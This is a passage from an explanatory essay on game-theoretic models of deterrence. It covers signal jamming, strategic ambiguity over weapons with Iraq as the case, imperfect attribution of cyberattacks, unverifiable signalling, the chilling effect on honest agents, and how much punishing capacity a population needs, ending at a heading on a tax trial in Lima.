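| Payoff of a target that can jam | 0.659 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| Payoff of a target that can't | 0.523 | 0.475 | 0.417 |
| Chance that a target that can jam acts | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Chance that a target that can't jam acts | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of punishment for an innocent target | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
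| Overall chance that the target acts | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Ma and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that a punisher that suspects jamming is harsher. Its harshness deters targets of both kinds, but it also punishes more innocent targets by mistake, which they say leaves everybody worse off. This is clearly right for the targets, since even one that never had any means of jamming drops from 0.523 to 0.417 as the punisher's suspicion grows.

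The explanation is incomplete for the punisher. Neither kind of target becomes more likely to act as β rises, but the overall chance of the act doubles because more targets can jam. Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.4 the punisher loses 0.096. Only about 0.013 of this comes from punishing more innocent targets, and the rest comes from the greater number of harmful acts.

Over that range, the punisher does better against each kind of target when it is more suspicious. Its payoff rises from 0.256 to 0.375 against a target that can jam, and from 0.811 to 0.85 against one that can't. Its average falls only because it meets targets that can jam more often. So if the target's real abilities stay the same, the punisher in this example doesn't benefit from being led to believe that jamming is unlikely, contrary to the paper's claim. Harshness does start to hurt the punisher at β = 0.6, where its payoff against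 a target that can't jam falls to 0.792.

A commitment would also help this punisher. At β = 0.1, it ignores about a third of its bad signals because it doubts them, not because it is unwilling to punish. If it could bind itself to punish after every bad signal, all the targets that can't jam would refrain, and the punisher would get 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.803 instead of 0.756.

Better evidence helps both sides. With no signal, the same payoffs would give the punisher 0.6 and the target 0.25, because the punisher would strike three times out of four. As α rises, the punisher strikes less and every payoff increases, except that a jammer's payoff stays at ½ wherever the punisher follows its signal. Jamming makes investment in intelligence less worthwhile, since a jammed signal is no more informative than a coin toss, however good the equipment is.

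### Why a target can't give the ability up

At β = 0.4, a target that can jam gets 0.5. If it could prove that it had dismantled its equipment, the punisher would treat it as if β were zero. The target would then get 0.523, and the punisher's payoff would rise to 0.778. If the target could only announce that it had dismantled the equipment, the punisher would have no reason to believe it, because a target that was believed could keep the equipment, act, jam the signal and get 0.659.

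Ma and colleagues overgeneralise when they say that both sides would gain if a target could convincingly turn its jammer off. At β = 0.1, a target that can jam already gets 0.659, so it would refuse to give up the ability even if it could prove that it had done so. Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2020) were more careful in the abstract of an earlier version, where they wrote that jamming benefits a target only if the punisher thinks the target is unlikely to be capable of it.

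### When the target doesn't know how suspicious the punisher is

In all these calculations the target knows β. Ma and colleagues also consider a punisher that doesn't reveal its suspicions. In their example, the payoffs are the same as above and α is 0.55. One punisher in ten puts the probability that the target can jam at 0.9, and the others put it at 0.1. The target doesn't know which kind of punisher it faces.

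The suspicious punisher always punishes. The trusting one punishes after every bad signal and after about a fifth of good ones. A target that can jam always acts, and one that can't acts 38 per cent of the time. The suspicious punisher expects a payoff of 0.735 and the trusting one expects 0.611, which reverses the earlier ranking.

A target can't adjust to a suspicion it doesn't see, so both punishers face the same behaviour. Punishing a guilty target is worth 0.75 and punishing an innocent one is worth 0.5. The suspicious punisher thinks there is a 94 per cent chance that its target has acted, so it expects punishing to be worth 0.94 × 0.75 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.735. The trusting punisher puts that chance at 44 per cent.

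Each figure is a punisher's estimate based on its own belief about the target, so the comparison doesn't prove that suspicion benefits the punisher. Ma and colleagues also accept that their main result depends on the target knowing how suspicious the punisher is, which is a strong assumption about enemies who spy on each other.

In the model, jamming is also free and perfectly effective. Ma and colleagues sketch a version in which both sides pay for their equipment, but they don't solve it. They also leave out informants who make false reports and disputes with several possible culprits.

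### Proving innocence by opening the doors

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, had studied a similar game without jamming. One country can secretly build a bomb, and its enemy decides whether to strike after seeing a signal of known precision. A country that hasn't built a bomb can prove it by opening its facilities. Some governments would lose little by doing so, but others would find it worse than being attacked, perhaps because they would lose face at home. The enemy doesn't know which kind of government it faces.

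Worse intelligence makes the enemy more aggressive, because the enemy expects the country to take advantage of the poor signal. In one example, α is 0.8 and there is a 90 per cent chance that the government is the kind that never opens its facilities. Such a government builds the bomb 82 per cent of the time. The enemy strikes after every bad signal and after 37.5 per cent of good signals, so a country that has built nothing can be attacked even when the enemy's intelligence is correct. The overall chance of an attack is 73 per cent. These numbers are so high partly because the country in the example gets a payoff of 1 for having the bomb and only 0.15 for living in peace without it.

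Very accurate intelligence makes attacks so rare that even a government with little to lose by opening its facilities no longer bothers. Refusing to admit inspectors is then poor evidence of guilt. A country in this model would also gain by leaking accurate information about itself to its enemy.

When intelligence is poor, making it more precise makes a country more likely to build, according to Jelnov and colleagues' formula. This contradicts their claim that less reliable intelligence never makes a country less likely to build. The enemy already strikes after every signal that the country has built, and as precision improves, it strikes less often after signals that the country hasn't. Building undetected therefore becomes safer.

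### Ambiguity as a shield

A weak country trying to deter a strong one can also protect itself by hiding whether it is armed. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) study this strategic ambiguity in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*. The strong country in their model can be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which always does, or an opportunist. An opportunist attacks a country it knows to be unarmed, but does not attack an armed one unless it thinks that country's leader is crazy enough to share the weapons with terrorists.

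Suppose weapons are cheap enough to tempt the weak country. If inspectors always reveal the truth, the country will try to arm, since an opportunist would attack it once the inspectors had shown that it was defenceless. If it can refuse inspections, the opportunist's doubt gives it some protection, and it may save the cost of the weapons. Ambiguity can therefore reduce the spread of weapons, but an opportunist that doesn't know the truth will sometimes attack an armed country.

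Whether the strong country gains from the ambiguity depends on the cost of arming. If weapons are very expensive, the weak country won't try to get them even under inspection, so ambiguity can't help the strong country. If they are very cheap, the weak country will probably try to arm with or without inspection, and opportunists would rather know whether it has succeeded. For costs in between, ambiguity can be better for every kind of strong country.

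Baliga and Sjöström also let the strong country speak first. Some opportunists then demand inspections, although the demand pushes the weak country to arm. Doves and hawks both send a friendly message, because they only want the weak country to stay unarmed. The friendly message works only if hawks aren't too common compared with doves, since otherwise the weak country will take it for a trick.

Ambiguity has different effects in this model and in the one by Jelnov and colleagues because the attackers have different motives. Jelnov and colleagues' strong country attacks if it thinks that a bomb exists, whereas Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist usually attacks if it thinks that there are no weapons. Doubt about a country's weapons can therefore deter the opportunist, but a country that hides its arsenal risks being attacked if its enemy is of the first kind.

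"Strategic ambiguity" can also mean that a punisher leaves its own response unclear. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* uses the term this way for American policy towards Taiwan. In the paper's model, the right kind of ambiguity deters China as if the United States would defend Taiwan, while Taiwan looks after its own defence as if the United States would not.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq serves as an illustration for all three models. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence wrongly concluded that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Ma and colleagues say he had disrupted the intelligence. If so, the case doesn't fit their model, because Saddam had no weapons to hide and still did not cooperate fully with the inspectors. In the model, a target jams only to hide something it has done, and an innocent target wants the punisher to see clearly.

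The other two models come closer. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that openness would have weakened Saddam at home and exposed him to Iran and Israel, and that he expected his regime to survive a war. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study of the regime which found that he told his inner circle there were no weapons but refused to remove the doubt because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack.

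*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) portrays Iraq's leaders as less calculating. They believed that further revelations about their weapons programmes would make the lifting of sanctions unlikely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. By 2002, any new admission of past deception would have strengthened the case for war. The regime also struggled more than outsiders realised to make its own officials cooperate with the inspectors. On this account, some of what looked like deliberate ambiguity resulted from the government's failure to control its subordinates.

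Historians also disagree about what the United States wanted. Debs and Monteiro argue that it mainly wanted to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. This fits a model in which the punisher acts on its evidence. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) contrasts scholars who emphasise such security fears with others who think the United States invaded to preserve and extend its hegemony. If the second group is right, clearer evidence of Iraq's innocence might not have prevented the invasion. In that case q was nearly as high as p, and Iraq had little to gain from giving up its weapons.

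## Punishing when the culprit is uncertain

In 1998, the US Department of Defense discovered that somebody was stealing sensitive data from its computer networks. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, so investigators at first blamed the Iraqis. The government even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

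A punisher with one suspect only has to work out whether that suspect acted, but a punisher with several also has to work out which of them did the harm. This is the problem of attribution. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses the 1998 case to introduce a model of it.

### Several suspects and one punisher

Their game has one punisher and any number of possible attackers:

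1. Chance gives an opportunity to one attacker or to none. An attacker with an opportunity strikes or refrains.
2. The punisher receives evidence, which is either some kind of alarm or a sign that all is well.
3. The punisher retaliates against one attacker, several or none.

An attacker gains something by striking and loses 1 if the punisher retaliates against it. The punisher gains v by hitting the guilty attacker and loses 1 − v by hitting an innocent one, where v is between 0 and 1. A strike always harms the punisher more than it can recover by retaliating. The punisher would willingly retaliate if it were sure who was guilty, so Schelling's problem of threats that nobody wants to carry out does not arise.

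The punisher can be wrong about an attack in three ways. A false alarm is when the punisher thinks it has found an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but this was an exercise by hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired. A detection failure is when the punisher misses a real attack, as Iran did when the Stuxnet worm was wrecking its centrifuges and its engineers suspected faulty parts. Misidentification is when the punisher blames the wrong attacker, as in 1998.

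Bayes' rule tells the punisher how much to suspect each attacker. Let aᵢ be the overall chance that attacker i strikes, fᵢ the chance that its strike produces the evidence in hand, and f₀ the chance that the same evidence appears when nobody strikes. The punisher's belief that i is guilty is then:

mᵢ = aᵢfᵢ / [a₁f₁ + … + aₙfₙ + (1 − a₁ − … − aₙ)f₀]

It retaliates against i if mᵢ × v > (1 − mᵢ) × (1 − v), which simplifies to mᵢ > 1 − v.

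### How one aggressor shelters the rest

Suppose two suspects each attack with probability 0.1, and only one at a time has an opportunity, so they never attack together. The punisher can tell that an attack has happened but not who did it. Each suspect is then guilty with probability 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. If v is 0.6, the punisher retaliates against anyone it believes guilty with a probability above 0.4, so it hits both suspects, knowing that one is innocent. Baliga and colleagues point out that a punisher with v below one half would never do this.

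If the first suspect becomes more aggressive and strikes with probability 0.3, the punisher's suspicion of it after an attack rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Suspicion of the second suspect falls to 0.25, below the threshold of 0.4, so the second suspect can now strike without being punished, even though its own rate of attack has not changed. It could double that rate to 0.2 before the punisher's suspicion of it reached 0.4 again.

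Baliga and colleagues prove more generally that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker strikes at least as often as before. They therefore criticise policies that treat each adversary separately. The American defence strategy of 2018 concentrated on China and Russia. In the model, such a focus encourages everyone else to attack, and their attacks make China and Russia less suspect.

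This process has only one equilibrium and does not spiral, because suspicion depends on how often the attackers strike relative to each other. If two equally aggressive suspects double their rates, each still bears half the suspicion. If false alarms are possible, each bears slightly more than before, because a larger share of alarms is now real. In some models of crime waves, by contrast, more crime stretches the police, which encourages more crime, and a society can get stuck at either a high or a low level.

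An attacker can also try to avoid punishment by making its strike look like somebody else's. In an extension of the model, the best attacker to imitate is one that strikes often and is easy to detect and identify, because evidence against it is convincing. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean addresses. North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. The case fits the model but does not test it.

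Lando's point about mistaken identity applies to these attackers, because no attacker can change how often the punisher blames it for a rival's strike. But misidentification still weakens deterrence, because the punisher holds back when it isn't sure who attacked.

### Evidence that strengthens deterrence

In the earlier example, two suspects each strike with a chance of 0.1. If every strike sets off an alarm, and the alarm also sounds in a tenth of the cases where nobody strikes, false alarms have a probability of 0.08. After an alarm, the suspicion on each suspect is 0.1 / 0.28 = 0.36, and the punisher does nothing. If the punisher halves the rate of false alarms, the suspicion rises to 0.1 / 0.24 = 0.42 and it retaliates. Fewer false alarms make each alarm stronger evidence of a strike. They also reduce q in the deterrence condition, the chance that a suspect is punished for a strike that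 never took place.

Detecting more strikes has a similar effect, as long as the newly detected strikes are as easy to attribute as the old ones. It makes each alarm more likely to be real and raises p, the chance that a guilty attacker suffers for its act. If the punisher had the lower rate of false alarms but noticed only half of all strikes, the suspicion on each attacker would be 0.05 / 0.14 = 0.36, the same as if it noticed every strike but had twice as many false alarms.

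Deterrence works even better if attacks are always easy to attribute. If Iran learned to recognise a technical feature that appears only in American attacks, it would catch some strikes it used to miss, with no added risk of blaming anybody else. The United States would then strike less often, so Iran would be less likely to mistake other adversaries' attacks for American ones.

The least obvious way to improve deterrence is to miss an attack instead of misidentifying it. If an attack sets off an alarm but the punisher is never confident enough to retaliate against the real attacker, detecting the attack does not deter that attacker. It also makes the same alarm weaker evidence against everyone else. After 1998, the United States had reason to doubt that it could tell Iraqi hackers from teenagers. If such doubts made it unwilling to retaliate for a real Iraqi attack, it would have been better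 off not detecting the teenagers at all.

### Evidence that weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show how detection can backfire in an example where Iran is the punisher and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Each attacker has an opportunity a third of the time, and there are no false alarms. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. It can receive two kinds of alarm, A and B, with these probabilities:

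| | No alarm | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi strike | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Israeli strike, at first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli strike, after Iran improves its detection | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

At first, Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to strike and Saudi Arabia takes half. Alarm A makes Iran 76 per cent sure that Israel is guilty, and alarm B makes it certain that Saudi Arabia is. Iran retaliates in both cases, which deters the strikes that its enemies want least.

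Iran then improves its equipment and detects every Israeli strike, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi strikes. If neither attacker changed its behaviour, the probability that Saudi Arabia was responsible for alarm B would now be only 38 per cent. Iran therefore stops responding to alarm B, and Saudi Arabia takes every opportunity to strike. More of the A alarms now come from Saudi strikes, so the probability that Israel was responsible for one falls to 62 per cent. Iran stops responding to alarm A as well, and Israel also takes every opportunity to strike. The overall chance of a strike rises from 0.43 to 0.67.

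Searching for greater certainty can also do harm, even when there is only one suspect. In another example, the United States sees signs of an attack from North Korean servers, but these may be a false alarm. The alarm occurs after three quarters of real attacks and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. An attack is worth 1/3 to North Korea, and v is 1/2. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time and the United States retaliates after two thirds of the alarms.

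The Americans then discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, and they find it in a quarter of all attacks. They always retaliate when they find it. When they see the ordinary alarm without it, they are less sure that the attack is real, because a real attack might well have contained the snippet. They now retaliate after only a third of ordinary alarms, and North Korea attacks a third of the time, up from a quarter.

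The new evidence is strictly better, since the Americans could ignore the snippet and act on what they knew before. But they can't make themselves ignore it, and North Korea knows this. In this example, the more accurate retaliation doesn't make up for the extra attacks. The Americans' expected payoff changes from −K/4 to −K/3 + 1/24, where K is the harm they suffer if attacked. This is a decrease whenever K is above 1/2, as the model assumes.

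In Ma and colleagues' jamming game, by contrast, more precise evidence helped the punisher because it made every bad signal more incriminating. The snippet incriminates some attackers more but makes the ordinary alarm less incriminating. The punisher relies on the ordinary alarm because the snippet is found too rarely to deter attacks on its own.

Baliga and colleagues conclude that pursuing too much certainty is usually a mistake, which is too strong as general advice. Their reasoning concerns the number of attacks, and they accept that better evidence also spares innocent suspects, so the overall effect can be good or bad. The harm also depends on the attackers knowing about the new evidence, so a punisher that improves its evidence in secret can only gain.

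### Committing to a response in advance

So far the punisher has decided what to do after seeing the evidence, so it weighs only the benefit of hitting the guilty against the harm of hitting the innocent. If it could commit to a policy beforehand, it would also count the attacks that the policy prevents. Baliga and colleagues prove that under the best commitment, every attacker strikes less often than it would without one, or equally often. A government might approximate such a commitment by writing a military doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it.

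The best commitment need not be harsher after every alarm. In their example, a single attacker has an opportunity half the time, and a strike is worth either 0.25 or 1 to it, with equal probability. The punisher's v is either 0.2 or 0.6, also with equal probability, and an attack costs it 1. The evidence is as follows:

| | No alarm | Weak alarm | Strong alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
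| Strike | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The next table compares the results. The payoffs are calculated from the example's numbers.

| | Without commitment | With the best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of a strike | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chance of retaliation after a weak alarm | 0.50 | 0 |
| Chance of retaliation after a strong alarm | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Punisher's expected payoff | −0.425 | −0.256 |

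Without commitment, the punisher retaliates only when v is 0.6. Striking then raises the attacker's chance of punishment by (1/2 − 1/6) × 0.5 = 0.17, too little to deter even a strike worth 0.25. With commitment, the punisher also retaliates after half of the strong alarms when v is 0.2, although it would rather not. Striking now raises the chance of punishment by 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.25, just enough to deter the less valuable strikes.

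Because strikes are now rarer, only a quarter of weak alarms are real, and even a punisher with v = 0.6 needs to be 40 per cent sure before retaliating. Retaliating after weak alarms would also deter nobody, because these alarms are equally common whether or not the attacker strikes. A punisher that kept its old response to them would lose a further 0.025.

Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory has two problems. A server's location is weak evidence of who launched an attack, as the 1998 attacks by teenagers showed. Also, the more attacks a tough policy prevents, the larger the share of the remaining alarms that will be false.

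The extra threats do the most good against attackers whose strikes are easy to attribute or who are nearly indifferent between striking and refraining, so they should not always go to the most aggressive attacker. A country that will attack whatever happens may be the most dangerous adversary, but a slightly higher chance of retaliation won't change its behaviour.

A punisher may also gain by giving up some of its options. If it acquires a milder weapon, the punisher may be tempted to use that instead of its stronger one whenever the culprit is uncertain, and attackers then have less to fear. In the model, however, a more destructive weapon always reduces attacks. Baliga and colleagues see this as some support for the American policy of 2018 that allowed a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack. As they concede, the model leaves out the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons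 seem normal, and this omission is serious for anyone who wants to apply the result.

### Announcing strength that nobody can check

An attacker may also be unsure how much harm the punisher can do. A punisher can't easily prove its strength in cyberspace, because many cyber weapons exploit software flaws that the other side doesn't know about, and a demonstration would reveal them. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies whether a punisher can benefit from claims that nobody can verify.

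The model has one attacker and a punisher that is either strong or weak. The punisher announces its strength, truthfully or not, and the attacker decides whether to strike. The punisher then sees imperfect evidence of whether the attacker struck and decides whether to retaliate. A strong punisher hurts a guilty attacker more and gains more by doing so.

The punisher can't always be honest in equilibrium. If the attacker believed every announcement, either the strong punisher or the weak one would do better by posing as the other. Deterrence can't be complete either, since a punisher that expected no attacks would ignore its alarms.

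A punisher's announcements can be partly informative in equilibrium, with a strong punisher always claiming to be strong and a weak one sometimes doing so. In an example from the article's first version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), the attacker strikes 71.5 per cent of the time in this equilibrium, compared with 77.2 per cent in one where it ignores the announcements. Even unverifiable claims can therefore deter a little, and the punisher is better off.

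In a second example, the announcements raise the chance of a strike from 26.0 to 72.9 per cent, but the punisher's expected payoff also rises, from −0.260 to −0.249. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". Their formulas imply that the attacker strikes 96 per cent of the time when the punisher claims to be strong and only 31 per cent when it admits to being weak. A punisher that claims to be strong then retaliates whatever its evidence shows, so the attacker would not avoid punishment by refraining.

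The punisher gains because it rarely retaliates against an agent that has done nothing when attacks are almost certain, and because the attacks fall more heavily on strong punishers, which recover nine tenths of their losses by retaliating. A strong punisher's payoff improves from −0.260 to −0.118, while a weak one's worsens to −0.311.

Welburn and colleagues infer that deterrence may not always be the right goal. Their example supports this only weakly. The average gain is 0.011, and it comes with almost three times as many attacks. The example also assumes that retaliation can make up for most of the damage, which is plausible if retaliating cuts short an attack in progress but not if the attacker has already copied the files. The equilibrium with fewer attacks also exists for the same numbers, and the model doesn't determine which of the two would occur.

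### When the act is known but the motive is not

Sometimes the punisher knows who acted but not why. A doctor who performs a Caesarean section that goes wrong may have thought the patient needed it, or may have wanted the higher fee. A penalty severe enough to deter greedy doctors may also stop honest ones from operating when they should, which is known as the chilling effect.

Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, model an agent that chooses between a risky project and a safe alternative. The project is worth 1 to society if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and the safe alternative is worth 0. An honest agent has the same values as society, while a biased one gets 1 from the project whether or not it succeeds. The agent's evidence about the project consists of a record that a court could check later, such as a test result, and its own judgement, which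 a court can't check. If the project fails, the court looks at the record and punishes an agent it thinks is probably biased.

In the main case, the agent ought to go ahead if either piece of evidence is favourable. The difficulty arises when the record is unfavourable. An honest agent whose own judgement favours the project should still go ahead, but a biased agent whose judgement is also unfavourable should not. Let z be the project's chance of success given both pieces of evidence, and F the penalty for failure. The honest agent goes ahead if z − (1 − z) × (1 + F) is at least 0, and the biased one if 1 − (1 − z) × F is at least 0. This gives two limits:

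- the honest agent tolerates a penalty of up to (2z − 1) / (1 − z)
- the biased agent is deterred by a penalty of at least 1 / (1 − z)

The value of z is higher in the first limit because the agent's own judgement is favourable there. The table applies the formulas to a project that succeeds 9 times in 13 and an agent whose judgement is right 75 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy of the record | Penalty needed to deter the biased agent | Largest penalty the honest agent tolerates |
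|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.32 | 1.89 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 0.69 |

When the record is 70 per cent accurate, a penalty of 1.5 deters the biased agent without stopping the honest one from following its judgement. This works only if the punisher can commit to the penalty in advance. A court that decides each case afterwards won't punish if it expects every project to be justified, so some biased agents will still take the risk.

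When the record is 80 per cent accurate, the law can only let both agents go ahead or deter both, whatever the penalty. Decisions can get worse even though the evidence has improved. With a bad record, failure is now more likely, and so is punishment for both agents. The honest agent gives up sooner because it also cares about the failure itself.

In this example, the window closes when the record's accuracy reaches 75 per cent. A more accurate record makes things worse only over part of the range of accuracy, because if the record were almost perfect, the agent's own judgement would hardly matter and severe penalties for ignoring the record would do little harm. Improving the agent's judgement always helps in the main model, because it makes honest agents more confident when they should go ahead and biased ones more afraid when they shouldn't. Kuvalekar and colleagues leave open how often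 real penalties are high enough for the chilling effect to outweigh the benefit of better records.

Punishing excessive caution as well would not work as a remedy in this model, because a biased agent is willing to go ahead whenever an honest one is. Inaction is therefore, if anything, evidence of honesty, and a court that wants to punish only biased agents has no reason to penalise it.

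## How much punishing capacity a population needs

A tax office, a police force or a government facing a protest can punish only some of its many targets, so each target's chance of punishment depends partly on what the others do.

### How many agents must be ready to punish

Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine a warehouse where robots from different designers fetch equipment and are meant to follow rules, such as returning every tool to its shelf. The rules work until a newcomer programs his robot to skip the return trip, which saves it time but makes other robots fail at their tasks. The original designer can't reprogram this robot, but she can program some of her own to punish it. She commits to the threat by making the punishment impossible to switch off and telling everybody about it. Punishers that evolve or learn have no designer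 to commit them in this way.

In the model, agents repeatedly meet in random pairs, and each one either obeys the rule or exploits the other. Two obedient agents get 2 each. If one agent exploits an obedient partner, the exploiter gets 10 and the partner gets −10. Two exploiters get −5 each.

The "minimized malicious payoff" is the lowest average payoff to which a punisher can hold a rule-breaker that responds as well as it can. Brafman and Tennenholtz calculate it by treating the punisher as a player whose only aim is to lower the rule-breaker's payoff. If the punisher plays the exploiting move, the rule-breaker can get −10 or −5, and chooses −5. If the punisher played the obedient move, the rule-breaker could get 10. The minimized malicious payoff is therefore −5. A punishment exists if this is lower than the payoff from obeying, as it is here. No number of punishers could enforce a rule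 that left obedient agents with less than −5.

A rule-breaker also meets obedient agents that never punish. If a share s of its encounters are with punishers, breaking the rule is worth 10(1 − s) − 5s = 10 − 15s on average. Obeying is worth 2, so it is at least as good if s is 8/15 or more. The designer therefore needs at least eight punishers for every seven agents that merely obey. In the deterrence condition, p is s, q is zero, the gain from breaking the rule is 10 − 2 = 8, and the harm from being punished is 10 − (−5) = 15.

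If punishers could push the rule-breaker down to −30, the harm would be 40 and the required share of punishers would fall to 8/40, or one fifth. Deterring a robot that shares the warehouse with 150 others would then take 30 punishers instead of 80. Needing fewer punishers helps because they are harder to program, since they must detect violations and then change their behaviour.

The designer can also reduce the number of punishers needed by choosing a different rule. In a second example, two obedient agents get 0 each instead of 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. The total payoff is then the same whether the rule requires both agents to hold back or requires one, chosen at random, to give way to the other. An agent can gain 10 by breaking the first rule but at most 5 by breaking the second, because the favoured agent already has its best payoff and the other can only improve from −10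 to −5. Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula gives a required share of punishers of two thirds for the first rule and one third for the second.

### When harsh punishment has to be carried out

Suppose a faulty robot ignores the threat of punishment. If it meets punishers in 8/15 of its encounters, it exploits 47 per cent of its partners. If a few harsh punishers replace them, it exploits 80 per cent, and each victim loses 12.

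Punishers may also mistake obedient robots for rule-breakers, which gives the obedient robot −10 instead of 2. If punishers make this mistake in a quarter of their encounters with obedient robots, obeying is worth 2 − 3s on average, and the required share of punishers rises from 8/15 to 2/3. If the error rate exceeds 7/12, no share is large enough.

If the harsher punishers make the same mistakes, leaving their innocent victims with −30, the required share rises from one fifth to one quarter. Obedient robots lose an average of 2 per encounter to mistaken punishment under either system. They lose 12 in one encounter in six under the milder system, and 32 in one encounter in sixteen under the harsher one. In this example, harsher punishment therefore concentrates the same average loss on fewer victims.

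Harsher penalties can also increase the total amount of punishment when agents differ in what they gain by offending. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US National Institute of Justice, argues that the total first rises with severity and then falls. Suppose agents' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and punishment is certain. A penalty of 2 deters a fifth of them, so the punisher inflicts 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 per member of the population. A penalty of 5 deters half and raises the total to 2.5. Above 5, harsher penalties reduce the total, which is back to 1.6 at a penalty of 8. A government that makes a mild penalty moderately harsher may therefore have to inflict more punishment than it has the capacity for.

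### Safety in numbers

Brafman and Tennenholtz's punishers can punish every rule-breaker they meet, however many there are. A police force with a fixed number of officers can't. Suppose that 100 agents each gain 1 by offending, that punishment does a harm of 4, and that the punisher can punish only ten of them. It chooses those ten at random from the offenders. An agent that is thinking of offending then faces these risks:

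| Offenders, including this agent | Chance of punishment | Expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 1 | 4 | refrain |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2 | refrain |
| 40 | 0.25 | 1 | either |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.8 | offend |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | offend |

The threat deters agents while fewer than 40 offend and stops deterring them above that number. If everybody expects obedience, a lone offender would lose 4 to gain 1, so nobody offends. If everybody expects mass violation, each agent gains 0.6 on average by joining in. The same rule, penalty and police force can therefore support either outcome, and near 40 offenders a small change in their number can decide which one occurs. With 35 offenders, the expected harm to each is 1.14, which exceeds the gain of 1, so some will stop and the risk to the rest will rise, whereas with 45 it is only 0.89, so others will join.

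Kleiman calls this "swamping" and compares offenders to prey animals that find safety in a herd. He thinks it helps explain why American crime rates remained about twice those of the 1950s and early 1960s even though the number of prisoners had grown sevenfold in thirty years. These figures can't establish the cause, since much else changed in those decades.

To deter the agents in the example even if all 100 offended, the punisher would need to be able to punish more than 25 of them, so that the expected harm to each exceeded 1. It might need this capacity only for a short time, because a capacity of ten is enough to keep the agents from starting again once they have stopped. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, conclude that making punishment more likely can reduce the amount of punishment inflicted. In the example, a punisher with a capacity of ten has to punish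 ten agents in every round of the disorderly state, but with a capacity of 26 it would soon have no offenders to punish.

The punisher could instead raise the harm above 10, as Becker's theory would suggest, but the law often prevents this. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020) note in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* that the United States tax authority can audit fewer than 1 per cent of returns a year, and that the penalty for negligently underreporting income is 20 per cent of the unpaid tax.

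### Announcing who comes first

A punisher can remove the bad outcome without extra capacity by replacing the lottery with a public list. It numbers the agents from 1 to 100 and announces that it will punish offenders in that order until its ten punishments run out.

1. The first ten agents know that the punisher will reach them whatever the others do. Offending would gain them 1 and cost them 4, so they refrain.
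2. The next ten can work this out. If nobody above them offends, the punisher will have enough capacity left for them, so they refrain too.
3. The third group of ten reasons in the same way about the first two, and so on down the list. After ten steps, all 100 agents refrain.

The punisher now has nobody to punish. A capacity of one would also be enough, though the agents would then have to reason through a hundred steps instead of ten. Kleiman and Kilmer make this point for any number of potential offenders. Chassang and colleagues prove it for taxpayers who can settle their debt or risk an audit. Random audits allow both high and low compliance, but auditing in a commonly known order allows only high compliance. Each taxpayer needs to know only their own place in the order.

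A list treats equal offenders unequally, which may seem unfair. Chassang and colleagues find this acceptable because everybody who complies gets the same treatment.

The chain of reasoning fails if some agents can't comply, for instance because they have no money to pay their taxes. Suppose that every fifth agent on the list will offend whatever happens. The first fifty agents then include ten such offenders, who use up all the punishments. Everybody further down can offend safely, which makes 60 offenders in total. If punishments were instead assigned by random lottery, and agents expected everyone who can comply to do so, only the twenty who can't comply would offend. One more offender would face a 10/21 chance of punishment and an expected harm of 1.9.

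The list does worse than this because it uses capacity to guarantee punishment for each offender near the top, although a one-in-four chance is enough to deter. But it avoids the outcome in which all 100 agents offend, which is still possible under the lottery. If the punisher can tell who is unable to comply, its best option is to put them at the bottom of the list. The other eighty agents then refrain, because nobody above them uses up the capacity. Chassang and colleagues derive a similar rule for taxpayers, ranking them by the amount they owe divided by the chance that they can't pay.

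In laboratory tests of the model, a known order produced more compliance than random audits, but the results only partly matched the theory. Players facing random audits did not consistently fall into mass violation, and players with a known order complied less than predicted. Telling players their effective rank, given how many others had already settled, improved compliance more than telling them only how many had settled. People seem to need help with the reasoning that the theory assumes they will do themselves.

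### A trial with taxpayers in Lima

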